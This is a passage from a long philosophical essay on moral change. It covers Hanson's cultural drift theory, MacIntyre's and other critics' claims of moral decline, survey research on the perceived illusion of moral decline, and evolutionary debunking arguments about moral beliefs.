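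To add arguments to the model, suppose that A has the better case and that after each round of copying, arguments persuade a tenth of the people who hold B to switch. A then takes over if more than a third of the population holds it at the start. If less than a third does, A settles at a sixth of the population, where copying turns people back to B as fast as arguments win them over. If arguments persuade more than one in nine of B's holders each round, A takes over even if no one holds it at the start.

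This may partly answer Singer's problem with timing. Arguments for impartial concern could have persuaded some people in every generation for two thousand years without winning a majority, until something else raised the number of supporters above the threshold. The model leaves out power and self-interest, so it shows only that a long delay is compatible with good arguments.

### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

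Hanson considers the ability to copy humanity's main advantage over other animals. Copying lets useful habits accumulate, but harmful ones have to be weeded out. An individual can try a new tool and drop it if it fails. It is harder for one person to change norms about marriage, or about what the law may permit, because other people enforce them. Hanson compares these norms to a company's rules on paperwork. No employee can change the rules alone, so better ones spread mainly when companies that have them outcompete the others. He infers that shared norms improve mainly through selection among whole cultures.

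In *Our Big Oops* he compares this process to steering a car, which works only if the driver can see and react fast enough for the speed and the bends in the road. He thinks four conditions kept cultures on the road in 1700 and that all four have since worsened:

| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands, mostly small peasant communities | One or two hundred national cultures, whose elites largely share a single one |
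| Selection between cultures | Strong, through war, famine and disease | Weak, mainly through slow differences in fertility |
| Change in circumstances | World population doubled in about a thousand years | The world economy doubles in under twenty years |
| Change in norms | Too slow for people to notice | Fast, with activists and youth movements seeking it |

Fast change would do no harm if it followed what helps a society survive, but Hanson thinks other things guide youth movements, so their successes are close to random with respect to adaptation. He therefore expects norms to become maladaptive, with some changing unpredictably and others moving predictably back towards forager values. Cultural drift in this sense includes more than the chance copying in a neutral-drift model.

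The count of cultures is the weakest part of the comparison, because the norms that changed most in liberalization were never tried independently in hundreds of thousands of cultures. Hanson himself names Christianity as an exception in 1700, and it is a large one. Villages may have differed over inheritance or courtship, but churches condemned usury across much of Europe, states decided whether their courts could torture, and empires ran the slave trade.

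Hanson's chief example is the worldwide fall in fertility, which he traces to about half a dozen cultural trends. The practice of having small families can certainly spread by copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* describes how Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman explained the fall in Italy this way. Italian women could surely have raised more than two healthy children, so having smaller families did not give them more descendants. The practice spread because women copied their peers and women of their mothers' generation. If daughters had copied only their own mothers, large families would have produced most of the next generation, and those daughters would have had large families too.

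The timing fits Hanson's theory less well. French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, when most people still lived in the peasant communities whose variety, in his theory, prevented such mistakes. He says these communities were forcibly merged into a French nation only in the late nineteenth century.

He projects that falling fertility will shrink the population and the economy and then end innovation, because in standard models of economic growth new ideas depend on the number of people. Small religious groups that keep having large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim, would eventually replace the present culture, just as he thinks Christians took over the Roman Empire. The Amish number about 400,000 and have doubled roughly every twenty years. They would need more than fourteen further doublings to match today's world population of about eight billion. That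 would take nearly three centuries, during which few of their children could leave and their customs would have to hold.

The decline in innovation is uncertain too. Ivan largely accepts Hanson's diagnosis, but notes in *Considerations on Cultural Drift* that Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who said his results were not a forecast. Ivan also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, leading scholars of cultural evolution. Boyd doubts that science depends so heavily on population size now that specialized institutions produce it, and Richerson stresses formal education. Hanson thinks Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics, but grants that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going.

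Hanson's latest writing deals more with morality itself and possible remedies. In September 2026, he wrote on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that morality is collective because people define and enforce it together. In October, he warned that civilizations might keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

### Objections to the drift theory

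Critics can reject the premise that shared norms improve only when whole cultures compete. Norms also compete within a culture, as when British gentlemen stopped duelling without a rival nation replacing theirs. People can also redesign norms as well as choose between existing ones. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, treats these as two distinct kinds of cultural change, and Lewens, in *Cultural selection*, argues that we don't need cultural selection to explain how practices become well adapted. Hanson can answer that competition within a culture favours norms that spread easily, and the Italian case shows that people who adopt such norms need not leave more descendants. The objection therefore refutes the claim that selection has stopped, but not the claim that it now favours the wrong things.

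People also reverse norms after noticing their bad results, without their culture having to die out first. American campaigners persuaded the country to ban alcohol in 1920, but it repealed the ban in 1933 after years of smuggling and gang violence. Hanson (2024) writes in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* that changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason", which allows for cases like this. Prohibition was an easy case, however, because its harms appeared within a few years and nearly everyone could see them. Low fertility does most of its damage after the people who chose small families have died. Hanson's worry is most plausible when a norm's harm is slow and hard to see, because argument is probably less likely to correct it.

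Even if we knew which norms were adaptive, we would not know which were good. Hanson thinks selection worked well in 1700, when serfdom, slavery and the subordination of women were widespread. He accepts that bringing back poverty, war and disease might restore selection but would do severe harm. A LessWrong post, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, adds that if the Amish replaced a liberal culture that had too few children, selection would be working properly. Anyone who regretted that outcome would be judging it by the values of the culture that was replaced.

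Hanson accepts much of that. In the comments on the post, he replied that we value things about our culture that would disappear with it, just as Romans who loved their culture had reason to resist its replacement by Christianity. He also argues that people who want their descendants to achieve anything in the distant future need those descendants to exist. On this argument, survival is necessary for other goals but isn't the standard for judging them. A liberal who accepts it has a reason to want more children in liberal societies but need not admire whatever norms produce the most children. Hanson also hopes to preserve democracy, though he suggests that its spread was part of the drift back to forager ways. His own account therefore implies, awkwardly for him, that drift can produce things worth keeping.

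### Luck and reasons together

None of the three claims implies another. The Han emperors' backing may have been contingent, but an emperor who weighed the arguments for each school would not have been following fashion. Conformity can spread an adaptive norm as easily as a harmful one, and Hanson thinks humans accumulated useful habits by imitating the successful. If wealth always returns people to forager values, that part of cultural drift would happen every time history was rerun, and its direction would not be contingent.

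A change in values can also begin by chance and still be a response to good reasons. In 1773 John Howard became high sheriff of Bedfordshire and found that the county gaoler was holding people the courts had cleared until they paid his fees. He visited other prisons and reported what he saw to Parliament, which abolished the fees for acquitted prisoners in 1774. Another sheriff might have ignored these prisoners, as earlier ones had, but Howard would have had no abuse to report, and Parliament no reason to act, if gaolers had been releasing them without payment.

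In the copying model, too, the outcome can depend on both luck and argument. When arguments persuade a tenth of B's supporters each round, A wins if it starts with 40 per cent and loses if it starts with 30. Luck may determine where A starts. But without the arguments A would lose even from 40 per cent, so a historian would be wrong to credit its victory to luck alone.

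## Modern value change as moral decline

Robin Hanson fears that modern norms will stop modern societies from surviving. Other critics think people have lost duties, loyalties and forms of worship that made human lives good, and that this loss would matter even if modern societies lasted forever. They think much of liberalization consists of this loss.

### MacIntyre's fragments

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre opens *After Virtue* (1981) with an imaginary catastrophe, which Oakes quotes in *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre*. After a series of environmental disasters, the public turns against science. Rioters burn laboratories and lynch physicists, and a new government abolishes science teaching. Much later, people try to revive science from surviving fragments. They use words like "mass" in roughly the right places, but without the theories that gave those words meaning, they cannot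 settle their disputes. MacIntyre thinks people today use moral words like "ought" and "unjust" in the same way.

The lost theory, according to MacIntyre, is an account of the purpose of human life. We can infer that a watch is bad if it keeps poor time, because we know what watches are for. Aristotle thought human beings also have a natural end, and Thomas Aquinas fitted this idea into Christianity. Moral rules and virtues served to take people from how they happen to be to how they would be if they reached that end. Early modern thinkers gave up the idea of purposes in nature but kept most of the rules. David Hume tried to base the rules on human feelings, and Immanuel Kant on reason alone. MacIntyre argues that such attempts had to fail, because the rules were meant to correct untrained human nature and nobody could derive them from it.

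MacIntyre gives the example of two citizens who disagree about tax. One has saved for years to buy a small house and thinks taking his earnings is unjust. The other is troubled by how unequal people's chances are and thinks justice requires the tax. The first appeals to what people have acquired fairly and the second to what people need, and MacIntyre sees no common scale for weighing these claims. Both also talk about what people deserve. He thinks desert makes sense only in a community that agrees on what it is trying to achieve, so he regards the word as a fragment of an older morality.

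Rules that have lost their rationale are easy to abolish. Captain Cook's sailors learned that Polynesian men and women were not allowed to eat together, but when they asked why, they were told only that it was taboo. Some forty years later, in 1819, King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii, and MacIntyre was struck by how few consequences this had. This gives him a different reading of the cases that Buchanan and Powell count as progress because people dropped unjustified rules. A rule about chastity or lending may be pointless, or it may only seem so because people have forgotten the way of life it served.

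People might be expected to have noticed the disaster MacIntyre describes. Kenan Malik remarks in *a book in progress part 18* (2012) that nobody has lynched a philosopher or burned down a seminar room. MacIntyre answers that the disorder itself keeps us from seeing it. That answer is suspiciously convenient, and it is hard to reconcile with the moral disputes people have settled, such as the one over slavery, which almost nobody now defends. MacIntyre could reply that people can come to agree without either side finding a reason the other had to accept, which is roughly what Appiah thinks happened with duelling.

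An article in The New York Review of Books points out that modern liberal societies do share an ethos, the acceptance that people hold conflicting moral principles. This ethos can help the two taxpayers live together peacefully, but it does not determine what the tax rate should be.

### Two other critics

MacIntyre's remedy is partly religious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he wants to replace liberal capitalism, by persuasion rather than force, with a morality derived from Aquinas and Aristotle. Patrick Deneen, a Catholic political theorist, makes a more political complaint in *Why Liberalism Failed* (2018). He argues that liberalism taught people to treat their ties to family, church and home town as choices they can revoke, and that as those ties weakened, people came to depend on the market and the state for help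 that relatives and neighbours used to give. So he thinks individual freedom and state power grew together, though liberals usually regard them as opposites.

These critics name fairly specific losses, including duty to parents, loyalty to a place or country, membership of a community one did not choose, and piety, which for the Romans meant dutifulness towards parents and ancestors as well as the gods. The decline of filial duty in South Korea and the lower standing of the dead that Gwern describes would both count as such losses.

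The British philosopher John Gray rejects the idea that history shows either moral progress or moral decline. In *Straw Dogs* (2002) and later books, he argues that scientific knowledge accumulates but ethical gains do not, and that belief in moral progress is a secular remnant of the Christian hope of salvation. He accepts that abolishing torture was an improvement, but argues that any such gain can be lost, citing the American use of torture after the attacks of September 2001. He also does not think there was ever a better age to return to. Gray's view is difficult to test, because a gain that has lasted two hundred years may still be lost in the next century. It does count against the assumption that past improvements are guaranteed to last.

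### Values and conduct

A decline in values differs from a decline in conduct. Suppose one Korean daughter believes she ought to support her father but does not, while another no longer believes she ought to. Deneen might regret both cases, but only the first daughter is failing by her own standard. MacIntyre's thesis is mainly about changes in values, whereas most of the evidence is about everyday conduct.

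Many people who complain of moral decline also seem to have conduct in mind. When Gallup asked Americans in 2022 what was wrong with the country's moral values, the most common answer was a lack of consideration for others, as Brenan and Willcoxon report in *Record-High 50% of Americans Rate U.S. Moral Values as 'Poor'*. By May 2026, the share who rated moral values as poor had risen to 56 per cent, and 80 per cent thought they were getting worse, according to Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low*.

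These answers are poor evidence about conduct, because they shift with the party in power. The share of Republicans who said moral values were getting worse was 97 per cent in 2023, fell to 39 per cent in 2025 after Donald Trump returned to office, and rose to 67 per cent a year later. Ordinary behaviour can't have changed that much in three years. The effect also appears outside the United States. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), in *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, surveyed 25 countries and found that in more than half of them, people who did not support the governing party were especially likely to call their fellow citizens immoral.

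### The illusion of moral decline

The psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, argue that people would believe in decline whether or not it was happening. They collected 177 survey questions about how other people's morality had changed, put to a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. A majority reported decline on 84 per cent of the questions. The result was almost the same for 58 questions from 59 other countries. People did make exceptions. For example, 59 per cent of Americans said that the treatment of African Americans had improved.

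Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked for survey questions about the present, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before, or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. They found 107 that pollsters had put to a total of 4.48 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. Each had been asked at least twice, at least ten years apart. If conduct had been getting worse, these reports should have got worse too, but they hardly changed. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers.

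Their explanation combines two biases that earlier research had already documented. People pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good, and the news supplies plenty of it. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, or lose their sting. An invented example shows why both are needed:

1. In every year, 70 per cent of what people do to one another is good and 30 per cent is bad.
2. Bad acts get twice the attention, so the present seems to contain 70 good acts for every 60 bad ones, or 54 per cent good.
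3. After twenty years people have forgotten a fifth of the good acts they noticed and half of the bad ones. They remember 56 good acts for every 30 bad ones, so the past seems 65 per cent good.

The apparent fall is 11 percentage points, though nothing has changed. With biased attention alone, every year would have looked equally bad.

If this is right, the illusion should weaken when people judge those they know well and when they judge times they cannot remember. Mastroianni and Gilbert tested both predictions. Participants thought that people in general had become less kind, honest, nice and good over fifteen years, but that the individuals they knew personally had improved. This experiment is a little fragile because the researchers excluded 217 of the 500 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and the perceived decline among people in general was no longer statistically significant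 when those participants were included.

The test with earlier times is more robust. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated people in 2021 at 4.27, people in the year they themselves turned 20 at 4.96, and people in the year they were born at 5.13. They rated people 20 and 40 years before their birth at 5.14 and 5.05. So participants thought the decline had begun around the time they were born. Transparent Replications' *Report #10* (2024) describes a preregistered replication with 533 participants, which found the same pattern.

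### What the surveys could miss

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts that people perceive moral decline but doubts that the data show the decline is imaginary. In *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* he counts only one item about current morality that goes back to the 1960s and three to the 1970s. Most of the items cover roughly 2000 to 2015, and few people who miss a more moral past have the year 2000 in mind.

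Respondents to the 1960s item were asked whether there is anywhere within a mile of home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night. About a third said yes, and the same is true now, although the violent crime rate is about two and a half times higher. Scott Alexander suggests that people who felt unsafe moved to the suburbs, where they feel safe again. The violent crime rate is also a doubtful measure of morality, because a country can hold it down by imprisoning more people.

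He also suspects that a small percentage of "variance explained" can hide a large change, and a calculation confirms this. The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted fell from about 45 to 30 per cent over some fifty years on his figures. If the fall was steady and the surveys were evenly spaced, the variance between years is

0.15² / 12 = 0.0019.

The total variance of a yes-or-no answer that averages 37.5 per cent is

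0.375 × 0.625 = 0.234.

The year therefore explains 0.0019 / 0.234, or about 0.8 per cent, of the variance, which matches the figure Scott Alexander found for this question. Yet the share of trusting people fell by a third. Even if trust had fallen steadily from 100 per cent to zero, the year would explain only a third of the variance, because people differ so much within any one year. Mastroianni and Gilbert's claim that the reports were stable may still be right for most items, but this statistic can't establish it.

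Their claim that Americans have reported decline at a constant rate since 1949 has a similar problem. *Bad to worse?* (2026) points out that the 177 items contain more than 70 different questions, and that changes in wording from year to year can hide a trend. The blog's author looked at one question that pollsters had often repeated, about satisfaction with the country's morals and ethics, and found that satisfaction had clearly fallen. If pessimism has grown, a fixed quirk of memory can't be the whole cause, but angrier politics or gloomier news might explain the growth.

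In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Moral Decline*, the philosophers Smith, Smith and Stocks object on logical grounds that steady reports about one's contemporaries do not strictly contradict a decline. They are right, but survey evidence can make a decline unlikely without contradicting it. Their objection is stronger if people's expectations fall along with behaviour. Ecologists have found this among people who live with a deteriorating environment. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* describes a study in Italy in which the youngest fishers named over 80 per cent fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did. People who grew up among ruder neighbours might likewise call those neighbours polite. Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that most of their survey questions are about specific acts, such as letting a stranger go first, whose meaning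 has not changed.

### Trust and cooperation

The fall in trust is the best evidence of moral decline. Silver, Keeter and colleagues (2025), in *Americans’ Trust in One Another*, report that the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018, which differs slightly from Scott Alexander's figures. Their own poll in 2023–24 also found 34 per cent, so the fall may have stopped. Each recent generation has been less trusting than the one before. The measured level of trust depends heavily on the question's wording. The usual question offers "you can't be too careful" as the alternative, but when Pew Research Center offered the blunter alternative that most people can't be trusted, 55 per cent said that most people can be.

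But trust is a belief about other people's conduct, so it can fall even if that conduct stays the same. Silver and colleagues mention political polarization, inequality and changes in the news as possible causes, but do not claim to have shown that any of them is responsible. They also find that trust is lower among Black Americans (21 per cent) than among white Americans (40 per cent), and suggest that experience of discrimination is part of the reason. Low trust can therefore reflect how people have been treated over a long time as well as how they are treated now.

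More direct evidence of conduct is scarce. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite an analysis by Yuan and colleagues of experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. American players cooperated more often in 2017 than in 1956, though most people wrongly guess that cooperation fell. If Americans became more willing to cooperate with strangers while trusting them less, falling trust is weak evidence of worse behaviour. However, the stakes in a laboratory game are low, and good conduct in one is no evidence of how the same people treat an ageing parent.

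### Different standards

Scott Alexander's deeper objection is that the survey items leave out most of what traditional people mean by morality. He found none about sex, marriage, religion, patriotism, hard work or respect for elders. Someone who grew up in the 1940s may have learned that a good person goes to church and stays chaste until marriage. By his figures, church membership in the United States fell from 75 to 50 per cent between 1940 and 2020, while premarital sex rose from 20 to 75 per cent. A person with those values who calls this a decline is not misremembering the past. Mastroianni and Gilbert quote the Roman historian Livy, who lamented the moral collapse of his own age two thousand years ago, to show that people have always made this complaint. Scott Alexander replies that the Romans had once let a husband kill his wife for drinking, and that by Livy's standards the decline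 was real.

He therefore proposes that each generation absorbs the standards of its youth and then sees other people stop trying to meet them. This would explain why the decline seems to begin at birth. The decades before one's birth should also look worse, because people then were not trying to meet those standards either. The original experiment found slight evidence of this, but in the replication, ratings for twenty and forty years before birth were practically equal. Perhaps participants knew too little about those decades to rate them lower.

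A recent experiment supports that guess. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in Britain and the United States talk to either a current AI language model or one trained only on text from before 1930. Participants predicted how their model would judge cases such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. Before the conversation, both groups thought people a hundred years ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do now. Afterwards, those who had talked to the pre-1930 model lowered their rating of the past from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7 and no longer perceived a decline. The other group barely changed its view of the decline.

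Participants learned from a model trained on old books and newspapers that the past had different values, but such a model cannot show how kindly people behaved in 1930. They seem to have rated the past lower for views they reject. Like the traditionalists Scott Alexander describes, they were judging one period by the standards of another.

### What a fair test would need

None of these surveys can refute MacIntyre. Mastroianni and Gilbert deliberately excluded questions whose moral importance is disputed or has changed, such as those about church attendance and men holding doors for women. That was sensible for a study of kindness and honesty, but it left out the duties whose loss traditionalists complain about. The study's data on current conduct also begin in 1965, whereas MacIntyre thinks the damage was done in the Enlightenment, so he could be right even if conduct has stayed level since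 1965. People can also go on being kind out of habit after they have lost any shared account of why they should be, just as the survivors in his story can follow a laboratory manual.

A fairer test would first settle which moral standard to use. Simply adopting the values of 1940 would only reverse the hindsight problem, so the critic has to argue that the older standard was good, as MacIntyre does by appealing to human purpose. Researchers would then need to distinguish giving up a standard from failing to live up to it. Yakura and colleagues did this by asking separately how much people value being kind and honest and how well they live up to those values. No such surveys exist for earlier centuries, so historians would have to compare what sermons and laws demanded with what court and parish records show people doing.

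The test should also cover the particular losses that critics name. They have some evidence for a loss of community. Silver and colleagues report that about a quarter of Americans know most or all of their neighbours, down from three in ten in 2018, and that Americans spend more time alone than they used to. Other supposed losses may partly reflect changes in need. Scott Alexander suggests that wealth weakens virtues it makes less necessary, such as hard work and chastity, and strengthens those it makes easier, such as compassion. A father with a good pension needs his daughter's money less, so if she gives him less, that does not by itself show that she cares less about him.

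MacIntyre's main claim needs a different kind of evidence, but Meléndez argues in *Macintyre's After Virtue and the Disagreement about Disagreement* that even a careful reader will have trouble identifying the book's central thesis. If the thesis is that people can settle moral disputes only when they share an account of human purpose, historians can compare societies that had one with societies that do not. Usury is a good first case. Medieval theologians shared Aristotle, Aquinas and the Bible, but they still argued for centuries over whether a lender could charge for risk or forgone profit, and gradually allowed more of these charges. MacIntyre could call this a tradition correcting itself by its own standards, but he would then have to show that modern arguments about tax or abortion never lead to similar corrections.

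## Whether the origins of changing moral beliefs discredit them

A South Korean who thinks that grown children owe their parents no support may have weighed the arguments, or may simply have grown up in a smaller and richer family than her grandmother did. If wealth or imitation gave her the belief, she may have no good grounds for it. A *debunking argument* is an argument that a belief is unjustified because what caused it was insensitive to whether it is true. In general form it goes:

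1. Some process caused a person to hold a belief (the causal premise).
2. The process would have caused the belief whether or not it was true (the insensitivity premise).
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

The philosopher Richard Joyce applied this form of argument to a case outside morality, in a passage that Sinclair quotes in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. A man believes that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, then discovers that someone once slipped him a pill that makes people believe this. The belief is true, but he should now doubt it, because the pill would have worked just as well if Napoleon had won. He can recover the belief by checking a history book. A successful debunking argument therefore takes away someone's grounds for a belief without showing that the belief is false or that no better grounds exist.

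Showing that a belief is false takes more than discrediting its origins. In another of Joyce's examples, John is so paranoid that he would think Sally was out to get him whatever she did. His belief is worthless as evidence, but we need separate information about Sally to conclude that it is probably wrong. Joyce thinks that moral beliefs are probably false, but the lecture handout *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022) objects that his reason for this would be enough without any premise about evolution.

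The insensitivity premise is the harder one to establish. Humans evolved the ability to notice boulders because it helped them survive, but it helped because the boulders were there, so an evolved belief can still depend on the truth. The premise is also hard to test if slavery is wrong in every possible history, because there is then no history in which slavery is permissible to compare with ours. Many debunkers therefore rely on the weaker claim that we can explain why people hold a belief without assuming it is true.

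Sinclair argues that moral beliefs are not discredited merely because moral facts play no part in explaining them. Tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in explaining why I expect it, yet my expectation is justified. Or suppose I judge that Jones acts wrongly in torturing someone because I see that he is causing agony. The explanation of my judgement includes the agony but not the wrongness. But if the agony is what makes the act wrong, my judgement still depends on the right thing. Sinclair admits that this reply is somewhat unsettling, since it assumes that the torture is wrong. The reply is fair against a debunker who claims to have proved that moral beliefs are unjustified, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants to know whether agony matters in the first place.

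### Street and Joyce on evolution

Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, summarizes the evolutionary version of the argument: you believe what you do because you evolved to, so you are not justified in believing it. Like Singer, Joyce begins with help between relatives and the returning of favours. Natural selection favours helping a relative when

*rB > C*,

where *B* is the benefit to the recipient, *C* is the cost to the helper and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is ½, so selection favours giving up one child of one's own only if a brother or sister thereby has more than two extra. A mere desire to help can give way to tiredness or a stronger desire, so Joyce thinks selection favoured people who believed they were *required* to help. That belief would have been useful even if no moral requirements existed.

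Joyce wants to explain why people make moral judgements at all, while Sharon Street is more interested in the content of those judgements. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she notes that people nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. They could in principle have believed the opposite, but creatures that did would have left few descendants. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that circumstances called for killing another man's children.

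Street asks moral realists how the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values are related to the moral truths realists believe in. If there is no relation, she argues, forming values under natural selection is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Our values would match the moral truth only by an extraordinary coincidence, so most of our moral beliefs would probably be wrong.

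Alternatively, evolution might have led people towards moral truths because ancestors who could perceive those truths had more children. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better, which explains moral judgements by their usefulness without appealing to moral truths. A Venus flytrap responds usefully to its circumstances when it snaps shut on an insect. The judgement that one should repay help also leads humans to respond usefully to their circumstances, and it would do so whether or not it was true.

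The realist might answer that cooperation is right for the same reason that it was useful. David Enoch, for example, suggests that survival is good and that selection, by favouring beliefs that promote survival, pushed people roughly towards the truth. Like the reply about Jones, this defends moral beliefs by assuming one of them, in this case that survival is good.

Street concludes that realism is false but does not give up on moral judgement. She thinks moral truth depends on people's own values, so the causes of those values don't discredit them. People can still make mistakes. On this kind of view, a man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if his judgement would not survive reflection on everything else he values.

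The causal premise also needs evidence. Street calls her evolutionary claims speculative and makes her argument conditional on their being roughly correct. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* challenges the plausibility of both her hypotheses and Joyce's.

### Changes too fast for evolution

Huemer objects to evolutionary debunkers that genes change too slowly to explain liberalization. A cause that stays the same cannot explain a change by itself. Street can reply that selection shaped only basic tendencies, which culture and reflection then developed in different directions. This reply is plausible, but it leaves the debunker without an explanation of the change. In *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, Leffler (2024) compares explaining the change by selection to explaining our present values by the Big Bang, which is one of their causes but tells us very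 little about them.

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, tries to explain changes in moral beliefs without appealing to moral truth. He argues that most people have always disliked being bullied or living in fear. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he says that men in foraging bands joined together to stop anyone from dominating them. But peasants could rarely resist a king with an army, so farming societies stayed hierarchical for a long time. When majorities gained political power, they often used it to demand better treatment for themselves.

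Cofnas thinks three further processes spread these gains:

- **Imitation of successful revolts.** In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the state constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won.
- **Empathy.** People tend to sympathize with those they have close contact with, and *Uncle Tom's Cabin* made many white readers sympathize with slaves they had never met.
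- **Pacification.** States became better at preventing violence, and people who rarely saw it became more sensitive to it. The American murder rate roughly halved after the 1990s, though Americans had surely not become more opposed to murder.

Cofnas has a good argument that self-interest mattered. If the American colonists had recognized a moral truth about equality, they should have seen at once that it applied to their slaves. The French revolutionaries likewise declared the rights of man and then banned women's political clubs. But self-interest does not explain why people with power gave way. The Massachusetts court had little to gain by freeing Elizabeth Freeman from slavery. Cofnas suggests that a strong abolitionist movement had made the court receptive, but this does not explain what had persuaded the abolitionists.

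Cofnas's answer would be empathy, which he thinks evolved to promote help among relatives and partners. He says realists must show that empathy also detects moral truth. But Freeman wanted to be free because slavery was bad for her, and white sympathizers responded to the same harm. If that harm is what makes slavery wrong, as Luco holds, then Freeman, acting from self-interest, and the sympathizers, acting from empathy, were both responding to a good reason for abolition. Cofnas can therefore explain abolition without Huemer's moral truths, but his explanation still allows that abolition was a response to good reasons. He also grants that the spread of liberal values does not, by itself, support either realism or its denial.

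### Nietzsche and the accident of birth

Friedrich Nietzsche offered a more hostile history of pity and equality in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). He claimed that ancient nobles first used "good" for themselves and "bad" for the common people. In his account, the weak resented the nobles but could not take revenge by force, so, led by priests, they called the nobles' strength and pride evil and their own humility and patience good. Nietzsche thought that Christianity spread this reversal across Europe and that modern demands for equal rights descend from it. If he was right, people admire pity and equality because of this ancient resentment.

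Nietzsche gave little evidence beyond the histories of a few words. Cofnas's description of foragers also suggests that men insisted on equality among themselves long before there were nobles to resent, though they too were weaker men combining against stronger ones. In any case, Nietzsche wrote in *The Gay Science* that a morality might have grown out of an error without this settling what it is worth. He judged pity by whether it helps exceptional people to flourish, and that standard needs its own defence.

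People can also doubt their values without accepting any such history. A European who opposes slavery today would probably have accepted it if he had been born in 1600. This is uncomfortable, but it doesn't by itself discredit his belief. A doctor born in 1600 would not have believed that bacteria cause plague, and nobody thinks this discredits bacteriology. The doctor's birth date matters because it affects what evidence he has. To debunk the European's belief, one would have to show that people's habits and incentives have changed since 1600 without giving them better grounds for judging slavery.

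Leffler generalizes Street's dilemma to cover influences of this kind. He calls an influence "contingent" if it does not reliably lead people to moral truth, which differs from the sense of "easily otherwise" used above. His target is non-naturalist realism, the view, held by Huemer, that moral facts cause nothing and that people know them by intuition. The argument runs as follows:

1. Unreliable social and psychological influences largely shape our moral attitudes.
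2. If these influences are unrelated to the non-naturalist's moral facts, our attitudes have almost certainly missed those facts.
3. If the influences do lead us to the facts, a good explanation of moral progress should include people's intuitions of them, and it probably won't.
4. So either way, we do not know the non-naturalist's moral facts.

For the third step, Leffler compares Huemer's theory with the hypothesis that trade makes countries think better of one another and so keeps the peace. Researchers can test whether peace follows trade, but Huemer's theory does not predict when or where a reformer will intuit a moral truth. Leffler also thinks his version avoids Enoch's reply. A single species might happen to have evolved values that fit the moral truth, but fashions are unlikely to match it in a similar way because they have supported almost every moral view.

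The first step is more open to doubt. Leffler counts teaching as unreliable because it can spread falsehoods, but science teaching can spread them too. He answers that we can check factual claims. Someone who grew up believing that the howling at midnight is a ghost can go outside and find that it is the wind. His case therefore depends on moral claims having no comparable check, and this lack was already the main weakness in Huemer's comparison with science. The argument also doesn't support the view that moral change is only fashion, because Leffler assumes from the start that some moral progress has occurred.

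### Whether reasoning can correct evolved values

Evolution also gave humans a general ability to reason, which they can use to examine their other evolved tendencies. Derek Parfit suggested that selection favoured humans for responding to reasons, much as it favoured cheetahs for speed. People can use this ability to learn things that gave early humans no reproductive advantage, such as that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If reasoning can lead people to such truths, it might also help them discover that a stranger's pain matters as much as a cousin's.

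Street replies that people can only test a moral judgement against other moral judgements. If evolution has contaminated them all, reflection is like cleaning dirty materials with dirty tools. A simple model shows when she is right. Suppose someone tests her answer to a yes-or-no moral question against three of her other judgements. Each points independently to the right answer with probability *q*, and she follows the majority. By the same arithmetic as in the model of conformist copying, her chance of being right is

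*3q² − 2q³*.

Reflection makes people more likely to be right if their initial judgements are better than chance, and less likely if they are worse. For example, it raises a 0.6 chance of being right to 0.648 but lowers a 0.4 chance to 0.352. Realists think our initial judgements are better than chance, but they can't prove this by reflection alone.

Street allows that people also reason from facts. Whether women were too frail for factory work and whether torture makes innocent people confess are factual questions, and evolution gave humans fairly reliable ways to answer them. An argument that starts from a value both sides share and corrects a factual mistake can work even if evolution influenced that value, as long as the value is worth keeping.

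### Debunking only some beliefs

Some philosophers use evolution to discredit particular moral beliefs and keep the rest. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution explains why people favour themselves and their families, which undermines those preferences. Evolution does not obviously explain the principle that everyone's good matters equally, since acting on that principle would often have left people with fewer descendants. If this argument works, it supports Singer's expanding circle, because the beliefs that keep the circle small are the ones their origin discredits.

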